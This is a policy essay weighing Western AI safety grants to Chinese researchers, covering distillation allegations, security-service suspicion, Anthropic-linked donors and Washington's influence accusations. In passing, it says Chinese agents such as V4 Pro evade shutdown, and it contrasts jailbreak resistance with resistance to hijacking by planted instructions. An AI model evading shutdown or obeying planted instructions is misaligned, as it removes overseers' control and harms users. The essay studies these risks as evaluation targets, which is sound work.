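AI advances flow both ways between the US and China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. An older example is Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning worldwide. Kai-Fu Lee, the institute's first head, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The institute is the closest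 precedent for a Western-funded AI research centre in China, and it helped the whole field while also training people for Chinese industry. However, it was a corporate laboratory doing capability research, and much larger than a safety grant could support.

China's own supply of researchers is growing quickly. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a study of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the field's most selective conference. In 2025, 41 per cent of them worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, compared with 27 and 46 per cent three years earlier. The study traced the careers of more than 10,000 people, which would put about 4,000 in China. A grant that trained five more, or brought five home from abroad, would increase that number by roughly 0.1 per cent. People who return may bring practical skills that others lack, but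 much of the change comes from graduates who never leave. The study attributes this to job openings in Chinese AI and tighter American visa rules.

Distillation is the most disputed channel. A developer sends questions to a strong model and uses the answers to train a weaker one. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations".

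Moonshot AI allegedly trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and DeepSeek allegedly drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models for R1 and V3. The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. In their view, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and saves them a lot of time and money. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

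When US Commerce Department officials privately raised the distillation of US models in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

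Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the new model still needs chips, but it can be cheap. AsiaOne describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. University researchers like these might apply for a safety grant, so a funder should decide in advance whether grantees may train on the outputs of American models.

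If the agencies are even half right, a few weeks of distillation gives a Chinese developer more useful capability than years of safety grants. The risk from those grants is then comparatively small, but a funder is still responsible for what its own money adds. The risk could also become relatively larger if Washington manages to stop distillation and cuts off more chips. Chinese developers would then value every remaining way to get more capability from less compute, including any efficiency techniques that come out of interpretability research.

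Another difficulty for supporters of funding is that the researchers whose tacit skill, access and trust justify paying for work inside China are also the people best placed to bring capability know-how to a company.

### When reliability is the advantage

Even if a funder could screen out every project that might raise a model's score on any capability test, a critic could still object that the more successful safety research is, the more it helps China, because companies and armies need reliability and control before they can use AI for anything important. A bank will not let an agent move money if it sometimes ignores instructions, and a commander will not send out drones that may disobey an order to return. Stopping DeepSeek's V4 Pro from evading shutdown would remove a good reason to keep it away from sensitive work, without making it any better at mathematics.

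RAND expects more robust and controllable AI to spread into strategically important civilian and military uses, which would make China a more formidable competitor. It also fears that a small improvement in safety could lead the Chinese military to trust a system that is still unreliable, a form of risk compensation that could set off a crisis.

Ren and colleagues mention a civilian version of the argument, which holds that self-driving cars are not widely used because they are not robust enough, so any gain in robustness is a gain in capability. They list it among several "dubious" intuitive arguments and prefer to measure correlations. But their measurements do not answer it, because the argument is about when people will dare to use a system, which tests of knowledge and reasoning do not measure.

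The counterargument is that a rival's unreliable systems endanger everyone, so the United States may gain from making them controllable even though China gains too. In the early 1960s, American officials gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks gave the Soviet Union firmer control of weapons aimed at the United States. American officials accepted this because an accidental or rogue launch would have been worse, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

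But American policymakers withheld the same lock technology from Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger. This is consistent with their decision on the Soviet Union if the test is whether unreliability is holding the other side back. The Soviet Union was going to keep a large arsenal ready with or without American locks, while Pakistan might have been more careful without them.

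Chinese AI companies look more like the Soviet case. They have already released agents with known shutdown problems to customers worldwide, so fixing those problems would prevent harm without enabling much additional use. The Chinese military may be closer to the Pakistani case. Doubts about reliability may well be delaying its use of AI, though nobody outside it knows by how much, and a foreign foundation should not remove those doubts.

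The objection is also weaker against grants than against safety research in general. American companies already publish reliability research that Chinese engineers can read, and few critics propose to stop them. The Chinese military does not need foreign grants to make its drones follow commands. Chinese companies and the Chinese state have the strongest reasons to fund the reliability work with the greatest commercial or military value themselves, so a grant for that work would add little and carry high risk.

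### Research that passes and research that fails

This suggests that a Western funder should turn down a proposal if a company that cared only about sales, or an army that cared only about winning, would pay for the result.

Several kinds of safety work could clearly strengthen Chinese AI capabilities. General improvements to RLHF make better products. So do many projects on supervising models stronger than their supervisors, if the only evidence of success is a higher score on difficult exam questions. Ren and colleagues found that such scores closely track capability. Realistic hacking environments with automatic scoring can be used to train attackers, whatever their designers intended. Unrestricted computing time can be used for any purpose. Work on the robustness of drones, targeting or battlefield image recognition strengthens military capabilities even if it doesn't involve language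 models.

Other work passes easily. Standards for reporting incidents and methods for verifying how much computing power a developer used give a company no new skills to sell. Removing a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens takes away a dangerous ability. Training a model to refuse such requests under attack has some commercial value, because customers and regulators dislike scandals, but it does not help an army fight. Tests of whether a model resists shutdown or deceives its users also pass if they only identify the problem, because a warning that V4 Pro evades shutdown gives everyone a reason to be careful with it.

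In hard cases, funders need to look closely at the project itself. Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to hijacking sound alike, and CAISI tested them side by side. But refusing to design a virus doesn't make a model more useful to an army, whereas an army would want an agent that ignores instructions planted by an enemy. Hijacking also harms ordinary users, and the known defences are public, so a funder might reasonably pay to help Chinese companies install those defences but not to invent stronger ones.

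Interpretability projects also differ in how much they could strengthen capabilities. Using existing tools to look for signs of deception in a finished model is unlikely to teach anyone how to build a cheaper one. But research on why some architectures learn more efficiently than others might, and developers short of chips would be the most interested in it.

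## How foreign money could be received in Beijing

A grant that never helps anyone build a stronger model could still do harm if it made AI safety look like a foreign project. The harm would probably start when an official, a commentator or a company embarrassed by a bad test result pointed out that foreigners pay for the research. The researcher could then stop getting invitations to standards committees, lose access to companies' models or have to answer questions from the security services. If colleagues who never took foreign money noticed and moved to less risky subjects, China could end up with less safety research than it had before the grant.

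Some people in effective altruism have a stronger version of this worry. They argue that if a large Western foundation started sending millions of dollars to Chinese university groups, think tanks and testing organisations, the Chinese government would see a foreign influence operation in an area it considers critical. It might then crack down on the whole idea of Western-style AI safety. On this view, safety ideas must arise independently in China. Outsiders could still help without making grants to anyone there, by holding Track 2 talks, not announcing grand national AI projects that would push Beijing to race, and producing demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour that are convincing no matter who made them.

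### Testing the argument

Officials could easily see such grants as an attempt at influence, because some supporters have described them that way. The LessWrong contributor who called for grants in 2023 hoped above all to sway elite opinion and policy, and a hostile official could quote that post as evidence of a funder's motive. People in China follow these discussions. One big Chinese technology company told Labenz that it has an AI agent read American writing on AI safety and report on it every day, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

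The claim that safety ideas must arise independently is weaker, because many already came from abroad and Chinese institutions say so openly. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, supervised a 2025 paper that cites a Western research agenda, "guaranteed safe AI", in its opening paragraph. Foreign origins have not discredited the ideas so far. Money may be received differently, since a person who is paid might also be taking instructions.

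Someone who wants to help Chinese researchers reach the right ideas "independently" also has a reason to hide the help. If the authorities discovered the hidden help, an ordinary research grant would look much more like the operation they feared.

The largest gap is between punishing a recipient and suppressing a field. Suppose that a grant adds a share b to the field's existing work, that a backlash would destroy a share L of the existing work along with everything the grant added, and that the grant has a probability p of causing one. The grant does more good than harm on average if (1 − p)b is greater than pL, which means that

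p < b / (b + L).

In 2023, three salaries would have added 20 per cent to a field of 15 people. Even if a backlash would have wiped out the whole field, the grant was worth making as long as the risk of a backlash was below about 17 per cent. If the field has 300 people, three salaries add 1 per cent. The risk then has to be below 5 per cent if a backlash would drive out one person in five, or below about 17 per cent if it would drive out one in twenty. These figures assume that the damage lasts as long as the grant. If it lasts twice as long, the 5 per cent limit falls to about 2.4 per cent.

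The 300 people and the losses are invented, but the example shows that a funder needs to know how far the trouble would spread as well as how likely it is. When the field was run mostly by expatriates and effective altruists, as the LessWrong contributor described it, officials could have suppressed the subject and lost little. Now they would be suppressing work that the state funds at Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They would more likely punish the recipient than suppress the subject, although this might still scare others with foreign connections.

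### What the Ministry of State Security has said

Chinese authorities are not publicly known to have investigated or punished anyone for taking foreign money for AI safety research. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and secret police agency, is also not known to have warned about grants for such research.

This is only mildly reassuring, because few Western grants to safety researchers in China are on record, so trouble has had few chances to arise, and a light penalty would probably never become public. Founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese AI firms now need official permission to travel abroad, according to HRIC (2026), a human rights group. An official who disliked a researcher's foreign connections could refuse permission for a conference in London, and outsiders wouldn't know why the researcher was absent.

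China's Ministry of State Security is openly suspicious of foreign research money in general. Purbrick (2025) writes in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* that the ministry has built a public profile on social media since 2023, with campaigns that try to make people suspicious of foreigners, especially Westerners, and show model citizens reporting them. In early October 2026, the ministry again warned of foreign organisations using research as cover, this time in connection with biological threats, according to Helmy (2026) in *China Warns of Foreign Espionage Disguised as Research*.

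One case published by the Ministry of State Security is uncomfortably close to safety work. Global Times' *State security authorities disclose espionage case involving Chinese scholar* (2025) gives the ministry's version. Li, a young university scholar who wanted to publish in prestigious international journals, approached K, a foreign academic who belonged to an overseas nongovernmental organisation. K asked for data from a company that was running a joint project with Li's university. Li found that the data was classified and told K, who kept asking for it. Li then arranged for a student to intern at the company and collect the data. The authorities stopped them before they could send it abroad.

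A safety researcher with a foreign grant could get into a similar position without bad intent. Suppose a professor in Beijing tests an unreleased model for a Chinese developer, and the funder asks for a progress report. Details of the model's failures may be commercially secret, and if the model can find software vulnerabilities, the state may regard them as sensitive too. Access to unreleased models is one of the best reasons to fund work inside China, but it also creates the greatest risk that a grant report could lead to an espionage case.

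Environmental research offers another comparison, because foreign foundations support it and most people think it harmless. In an alert about foreign nongovernmental organisations and foundations, the ministry described two thefts of geographical, meteorological and biological data from nature reserves. In one, a foreign professor confessed to collecting data "under the cover of academic cooperation", according to Dang, in *China's spy ministry raises alert over foreign NGO theft of 'environmental data'*. The ministry said it had punished the professor but did not say how. In the other, a foreign university, supported by a foreign nongovernmental organisation, had worked with the scientific management of a reserve in the south-west. The alert shows that a worthy subject gives a grant little protection, though not that China shut down environmental research or that every reserve with a foreign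 partner suffered.

People who report themselves may fare better. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026) describes a researcher surnamed Zhang who accepted paid academic consulting for a foreign company while working abroad and later took a job at a Chinese defence institute. Zhang told the authorities after realising that the consulting had revealed details of Chinese research projects, and escaped legal liability. Publicising such cases encourages others to come forward. A nervous grantee might therefore report an innocent funder as a precaution.

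All three stories come from the ministry, which chooses what to publish and has an interest in looking vigilant, and all three involve sensitive information. They are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a researcher who takes foreign money but uses only public models and publishes everything.

The ministry has also objected to the use of foreign money to spread ideas, even when no secrets were involved. On 28 April 2026 it accused two foreign-funded groups of promoting "lying flat", in which exhausted young people opt out of competitive work. It said that one group had funded media and think tanks and the other had paid influencers, according to Lingua Sinica, which covers Chinese media. China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, noted that the ministry had never before treated a social mood, rather than espionage, as a security threat. This is the best precedent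 for the effective altruists' fear, because the ministry could also blame foreign money for engineers' wish to slow AI down.

The ministry's claim met widespread scepticism in China, according to Chinascope's *Public Skepticism Over China's Claim*, and HRIC lists the backlash among the topics that censors deleted most in April. An accusation of foreign backing does not automatically discredit an idea with the public. But a safety researcher depends on a dean, a regulator and a few companies, any of whom could decide that the researcher is not worth the trouble, even without believing the accusation.

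In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. He names six risks, including threats to political security, espionage and data leaks, and American technology controls, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Martin's account does not list foreign funding of safety research among them. Chen also calls AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between major powers and urges self-reliance in developing it, according to the translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). So the ministry has singled out AI as sensitive and research money as suspect, but has not yet publicly linked the two.

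On 30 September 2026 Britain's security service, MI5, issued an alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, which it said was funding research on AI and other subjects for China's state security service. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to projects with the institute's money, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). If Chinese intelligence can use a research funder as a front, officials in Beijing will readily believe that Western intelligence can too, and they can cite the alert to anyone who calls that suspicion paranoid.

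### Companies and state media

In July 2026 a bipartisan delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the commission's first such visit in seven years. The delegates met government officials, think-tank experts and business representatives, but China's biggest technology companies refused to meet them. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) quotes Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, calling the failure to get those meetings "itself a data point". Analysts told Razdan that the refusal reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy.

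The companies had good reasons of their own to stay away. The commission arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Unlike a foundation, it reports to Congress on China's military and technological progress, so anything an executive said might have been used to argue for new sanctions.

In the same month, senior leaders of a big Chinese technology company, including its general counsel and its heads of communications and AI security, met Labenz and several other visitors. The executives insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear weapons. Chinese companies were therefore willing to discuss safety with some Americans while refusing to see others. The danger for a funder is that companies associate its grantee with Washington. The researcher could then keep a university post but lose the access that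 made the grant worthwhile.

State media have also reported on American money, though not on safety grants. On 10 June 2026, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* retold a report by the American journalist Taylor Lorenz about Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the political fund Leading the Future. The fund's backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Lorenz, a marketing firm working for the nonprofit offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat, and some of them did not say who was paying.

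The People's Daily Online article criticized industry money that promotes American AI, and said that hyping the Chinese threat helps win lenient regulation. Many safety donors want stricter regulation, so the article is not evidence of hostility to them. It also said that such campaigns could hinder technical dialogue and cooperation on AI risks. Still, it shows how a Chinese outlet could write about a safety grant. The article traces money from wealthy investors through a political fund, a nonprofit and a marketing firm to a young person with a phone. A grant that went from an American billionaire through a foundation and an intermediary to a laboratory in Beijing could be described the same way, especially if the laboratory had not disclosed the original donor.

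People's Daily Online also describes CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek as part of an American campaign against Chinese AI. If a government agency's safety tests can be dismissed as propaganda, a foreign-funded Chinese group that published similar results could face the same accusation. Research that finds faults in named Chinese models is therefore more likely to draw this accusation than work on general methods, though it may also be more useful.

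### Money with links to Anthropic

Much of the Western money for AI safety comes from people with ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also took part, according to Anthropic's announcement. Tallinn is also the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz is a main donor to Coefficient Giving. The overlap is likely to grow, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, as Fortune reported in October 2026. Some of that money will probably go to AI safety.

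Many people in the United States and Europe would take the donors' link to Anthropic as a sign that they care about AI safety. In China, Anthropic is a competitor that has asked Washington to hold Chinese companies back. Its policy paper of 14 May 2026 on the AI race recommends doing more to keep export-controlled chips from Chinese laboratories. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the English-language newsletter ChinAI, criticised this position as dogmatic. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in Beijing's Science and Technology Daily, complained that the company had urged tougher measures when it should have called for dialogue. In September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the proposed restrictions could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted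 AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called such talk "hostile" and "groundless".

Hostility to Anthropic extends beyond state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), an essay for ChinaTalk, describes a viral blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September. Liu argued that everyone should have cheap and open access to the best AI, and that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang finds the comparison abhorrent but reports that the online reaction was overwhelmingly supportive, with some commenters calling Anthropic "techno-fascist". The state-owned outlet Yicai covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to take it down.

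Viral posts attract people who agree with them, so the comments are a poor guide to what most Chinese engineers think. Zhang's more worrying observation is that the anger comes from Chinese technologists who had long believed that they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts. Some are now concluding that the Americans are simply anti-Chinese. These engineers would have to adopt the safety methods that a grant paid for.

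A foundation whose main donor owns Anthropic shares might pay a group in Beijing to test a DeepSeek model. If the group publishes a finding that the model is easy to jailbreak, a foreign bank choosing between DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude might pick Claude, which would in theory slightly raise the value of the donor's shares. If the group also advises DeepSeek to delay its release or keep the weights private, it is asking the company to give up one of its main advantages over Anthropic. And if DeepSeek shows the group an unreleased model, it has to trust that no details will reach Anthropic. Even if the donor has no say in the project and the researchers have never spoken to anyone at Anthropic, DeepSeek's lawyers could object, much as an American company would object to a tester whose funder owned shares in Huawei.

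A sincere donor could still face suspicion in Beijing. Zhang told a Chinese attendee at a machine learning conference that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he believes in democracy, and the attendee found this almost too simple to be true. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives do, and search for a coordinated plot against China. Judged by financial interest, a safety grant from an Anthropic shareholder looks like an attempt to weaken the company's rivals.

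Some Chinese commentators have been more generous. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff 2026) describes how AI Era, an influential WeChat account, gave a faithful and earnest summary of an essay by Amodei on the risks of AI in January 2026. The account called him "gentle and elegant", although the essay treats the Communist Party as a grave threat. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, another Chinese commentator, translated in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, traced the company's position to effective altruism and concluded that it rested on concern about the spread of dangerous capabilities, not on hostility to any nation.

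The sympathetic summary appeared eight months before Liu's post, so opinion on this subject can change within an ordinary three-year grant. A recipient who took Anthropic-linked money in January, when opinion was friendlier, might have had to explain it in September. Funders without links to Anthropic, such as public research bodies, would avoid this charge, though a grant from a foreign government raises other suspicions. A donor who had sold their Anthropic shares would no longer gain from a rival's trouble but would still be easy to associate with the company.

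### Official support for safety

The best evidence against a coming crackdown is that China's leaders have made AI safety an official concern. Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in person and said that the faster AI advances, the faster safeguards against loss of control must improve. The Politburo has also touched on the subject in a study session. A day after Chen's essay appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China released a new version of its AI governance framework that lists loss of control as a core risk.

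Labenz heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western psychological operation to slow the country down, but he met nobody who said so. He expects the idea to fade as the dangers become more obvious. People who held that view might not have shared it with an American podcaster. Even so, after Xi's speech, an official who called AI safety a foreign plot would be contradicting the country's leader. The expert in Global Times also treated it as a real global problem, and accused Amodei of turning it into a contest between countries.

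Foreigners also take part openly. Labenz ran into several Western advocates of an AI treaty in Shanghai, where they had come for public forums and closed-door talks. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), helped start a series of international dialogues on AI safety that has met in Beijing, Shanghai and Europe. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a public page from Tsinghua AIR, names the organisers as the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University institute. In a March 2026 report, CISS likewise names Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue as partners in its Munich talks.

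Tsinghua advertises its talks with foreigners on AI safety, so foreign contact alone probably doesn't taint such work. But this is evidence about talks rather than funding, since no Chinese institution in them publicly accepts a foreign grant. The state's interest in safety could make foreign money less welcome, because officials who regard a subject as a national priority may ask why outsiders should pay for it and what they expect in return.

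A funder can gauge some of the risk before sending money by asking whether the Chinese institution would announce the grant under the funder's real name, as Tsinghua does with its foreign partners in talks. A university that agrees has probably cleared the grant with the relevant officials. If it wants the money but won't name the funder, its staff, who know Beijing better than the funder does, have already judged how the grant would look.

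## How grants to China could be received in Washington

A grant that a university in Beijing gladly announces could still cause trouble for the funder in Washington. Critics there could accuse the funder of helping China with American money, or of serving a Chinese effort to slow American AI. These accusations need different evidence, because the first is about money and knowledge leaving the United States and the second is about Chinese influence entering it.

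### Helping China and slowing America

The House Homeland Security Committee's November report shows what the first accusation might look like. The committee found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. The foreword compares those models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked. One annex is about Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese military's cyberspace force.

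The committee was investigating American businesses' use of Chinese models, but a critic could easily apply its reasoning to a philanthropic grant. Companies adopt these models because they are cheap and nearly as good as American ones. Poor safeguards are one of the remaining reasons to avoid them, so a grant that improved the safeguards would help the models spread. A safety funder would consider that a success, but the committee would probably see it as increasing American dependence on China. The Human Rights Foundation has already attacked research funding, tracing American and British public money to work with state-backed Chinese AI laboratories.

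People who make the second accusation start from the fact that China would gain if the United States slowed down alone. They then look for links between Beijing and Americans who want a slowdown, such as shared donors, conference invitations or similar arguments.

Critics could attack the same grant in two ways. Suppose an American foundation gives $500,000 to a group in Beijing that tests Chinese models, and also funds a group in Washington that lobbies for limits on AI training. One critic could say that the foundation is improving Chinese products. Another could say that it is paying Chinese experts and American lobbyists who both want American companies to slow down.

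The foundation's natural answer to each critic gives the other an argument. It can tell the critic who objects to helping China that the Beijing group only studies dangers and makes nobody's AI better, but then it sounds like part of a campaign for restraint. If it reassures the critic who opposes slowing AI down that safety research makes AI more reliable and need not slow anyone down, it has admitted that China gets something useful.

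### The case for Chinese influence

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (May 2026) gives the fullest version of the second accusation. It describes three channels of influence: Chinese and Russian state media; a network of American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai; and foreign billionaires who give to American campaign groups.

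The institute campaigns for more American computing infrastructure, so it has an interest in discrediting opponents of data centres. Sam Lyman, who wrote the paper, used to be chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and before that worked for Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company. None of this makes the paper wrong, and much of it relies on tax filings and published grant lists that anyone can check.

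The paper opens with a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders held in the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, were Chinese. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue called the AI race between the two countries "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for "safe zones" of cooperation on safety. A month earlier, Sanders had introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres.

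Lyman calls the panel the culmination of an influence campaign. As evidence, he lists the two men's appearances in Chinese state media, including a 2022 China Daily article by Zeng and an interview in which Xue said that American chip controls had driven Chinese companies to innovate. Xue does hold a government post, and the audience was entitled to know about it. But the paper offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing arranged the invitation or told either man what to say. Chinese academics who want to reach English-speaking readers from Beijing often do so through state outlets, so these appearances are weak evidence of an influence campaign.

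The paper also moves quickly between subjects. Most of its examples from state media are about electricity bills, data centres or export controls, whereas the panel was about catastrophic risk. Lyman concedes that investigators would have to establish whether the three channels formally coordinate, and that Washington and Beijing may one day need to negotiate on AI safety.

Lyman's passage on the Oak Foundation in Geneva is the most instructive for a funder. Oak has supported the Global Environmental Institute, a Beijing organisation that works with the Chinese government, as part of an effort to reduce emissions from China's Belt and Road construction programme. Oak also funds four American groups that signed a letter demanding a halt to new data centres. Lyman presents the Beijing grants as direct ties to the Chinese state, then turns to the American grants and leaves the reader to connect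 the two. The paper does not show that Beijing had any say in Oak's American grants.

Republicans in Congress, including Senator Ted Cruz, have made a similar complaint about Energy Foundation China, a climate charity based in San Francisco with a large office in Beijing. They object that it gives money to American environmental groups while its leaders include former Chinese government employees. It is legally an American charity and spends much of its effort on China's own emissions, but that has not satisfied its critics. They would see a foundation that paid for AI safety work in Beijing and AI policy work in Washington in much the same way.

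### How strong the evidence is

In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Andy Masley (2026) examines several reports on foreign influence, including the Bitcoin Policy Institute's work. He finds evidence only of some ineffective bot farms, negative coverage in Chinese state media and a billionaire's support for fringe groups. Those groups, along with many angry locals, may have helped block data centres in one or two places. He thinks ordinary local opposition dwarfs all of this. In a Heatmap poll in August 2025, voters were evenly split on having a data centre nearby. By May 2026, 71 per cent opposed it and 21 per cent supported it, a far larger swing than such small groups could plausibly have caused.

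Masley has run an effective altruist network in Washington, so he has ties to the movement that many of these critics dislike. But he also favours markets and economic growth, and someone with those views might have been glad to blame opposition to data centres on China. His argument covers only data centres, so it does not rule out Chinese influence on people who worry about loss of control. That would need a separate investigation.

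China's public position also counts against the second accusation. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Chinese political leaders and commentators close to the government hit back, according to SEJ's *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026). If Beijing were secretly promoting a slowdown, it might have been expected to welcome the call. The accusers can answer that Beijing wants only the Americans to slow down and so rejects any deal that would bind both sides. That is possible, but Chinese researchers who call for restraint on both sides would then be a nuisance to Beijing, and a grant to them would hardly serve its plan.

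### The attacks on effective altruism

Trump administration officials have criticised the people most likely to fund safety work in China. In mid-September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI czar, said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations was demanding regulation that could handicap the United States. Trump called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) summarises the administration's argument as a fear of falling behind China.

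These officials had political reasons to speak up. According to Forlini (2026), *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, the administration wants to prevent AI regulation and fears that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies have driven up. The Pentagon was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, whose early staff and funders had many links to effective altruism. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" that he said was meant to force the military into submission.

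According to Forlini and Scribner, the officials complained that effective altruists would make America lose to China. They did not say that China was funding the movement. If a funder made a grant to Beijing, the officials could point to that payment to make a stronger accusation.

The attacks do not seem to have changed many minds. After they began, a Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A funder may therefore have less to fear from public opinion than from the few officials and committee staff who decide whose advice to take.

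Journalists have started to trace AI safety funding. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to build support for a government-mandated slowdown. It appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded. The article begins with *Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter from AI company employees, which two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise.

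The article then describes those nonprofits' personal and financial links. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy, a funder in the movement. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Encode AI's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

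Most of these links are public, and they show that a small group of donors supports much of the field, but not that anyone planned the campaign in advance. People who share a worry about AI tend to use the same forum, apply to the same foundations and sign the same letters without anybody directing them. But Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are also among the most likely sources of grants to China, and a reporter who has already charted their American grants would need to add only one grant to link the network to Beijing.

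### Concordia AI's visit to the United States

In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. The visit gave critics something close to a test case. Politico reported the visit on 18 November, and this account relies on a summary of that story, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

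The delegates also met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and joined events around the United Nations General Assembly. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, said the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

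Those are sensible questions, and few people outside China can answer them well. But a hostile writer could describe the meetings as a Beijing organisation visiting America's best-known AI company to discuss slowing down. Someone worried about leaks could ask what the visitors learned from OpenAI's engineers. Both stories would be more compelling if an American foundation had paid for the trip.

The visit came at a difficult time politically. That same week, Reuters reported that the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairmen were investigating that use. Even so, no member of Congress or senior official is known to have attacked the visit. This is mildly encouraging, but nobody reported that an American donor had paid for the trip, so it is still unclear how Washington would react to a grant.

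### The grant to the Wuhan laboratory

The worst American precedent is a grant for virus research. In May 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, awarded a grant called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence" to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. EcoHealth hoped to help prevent pandemics by studying viruses that might pass from animals to people. It did part of the work through the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

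The sums were small. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, puts the award at $3.75 million. About $600,000 of it went to the Wuhan institute and $200,000 to Wuhan University, according to *Federal Watchdog Slams Fauci's Agency and EcoHealth Over Deal With Wuhan Lab*, an account of the audit in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted seven subawards totaling just over $2 million to three Chinese institutions, including these two, between 2014 and 2021.

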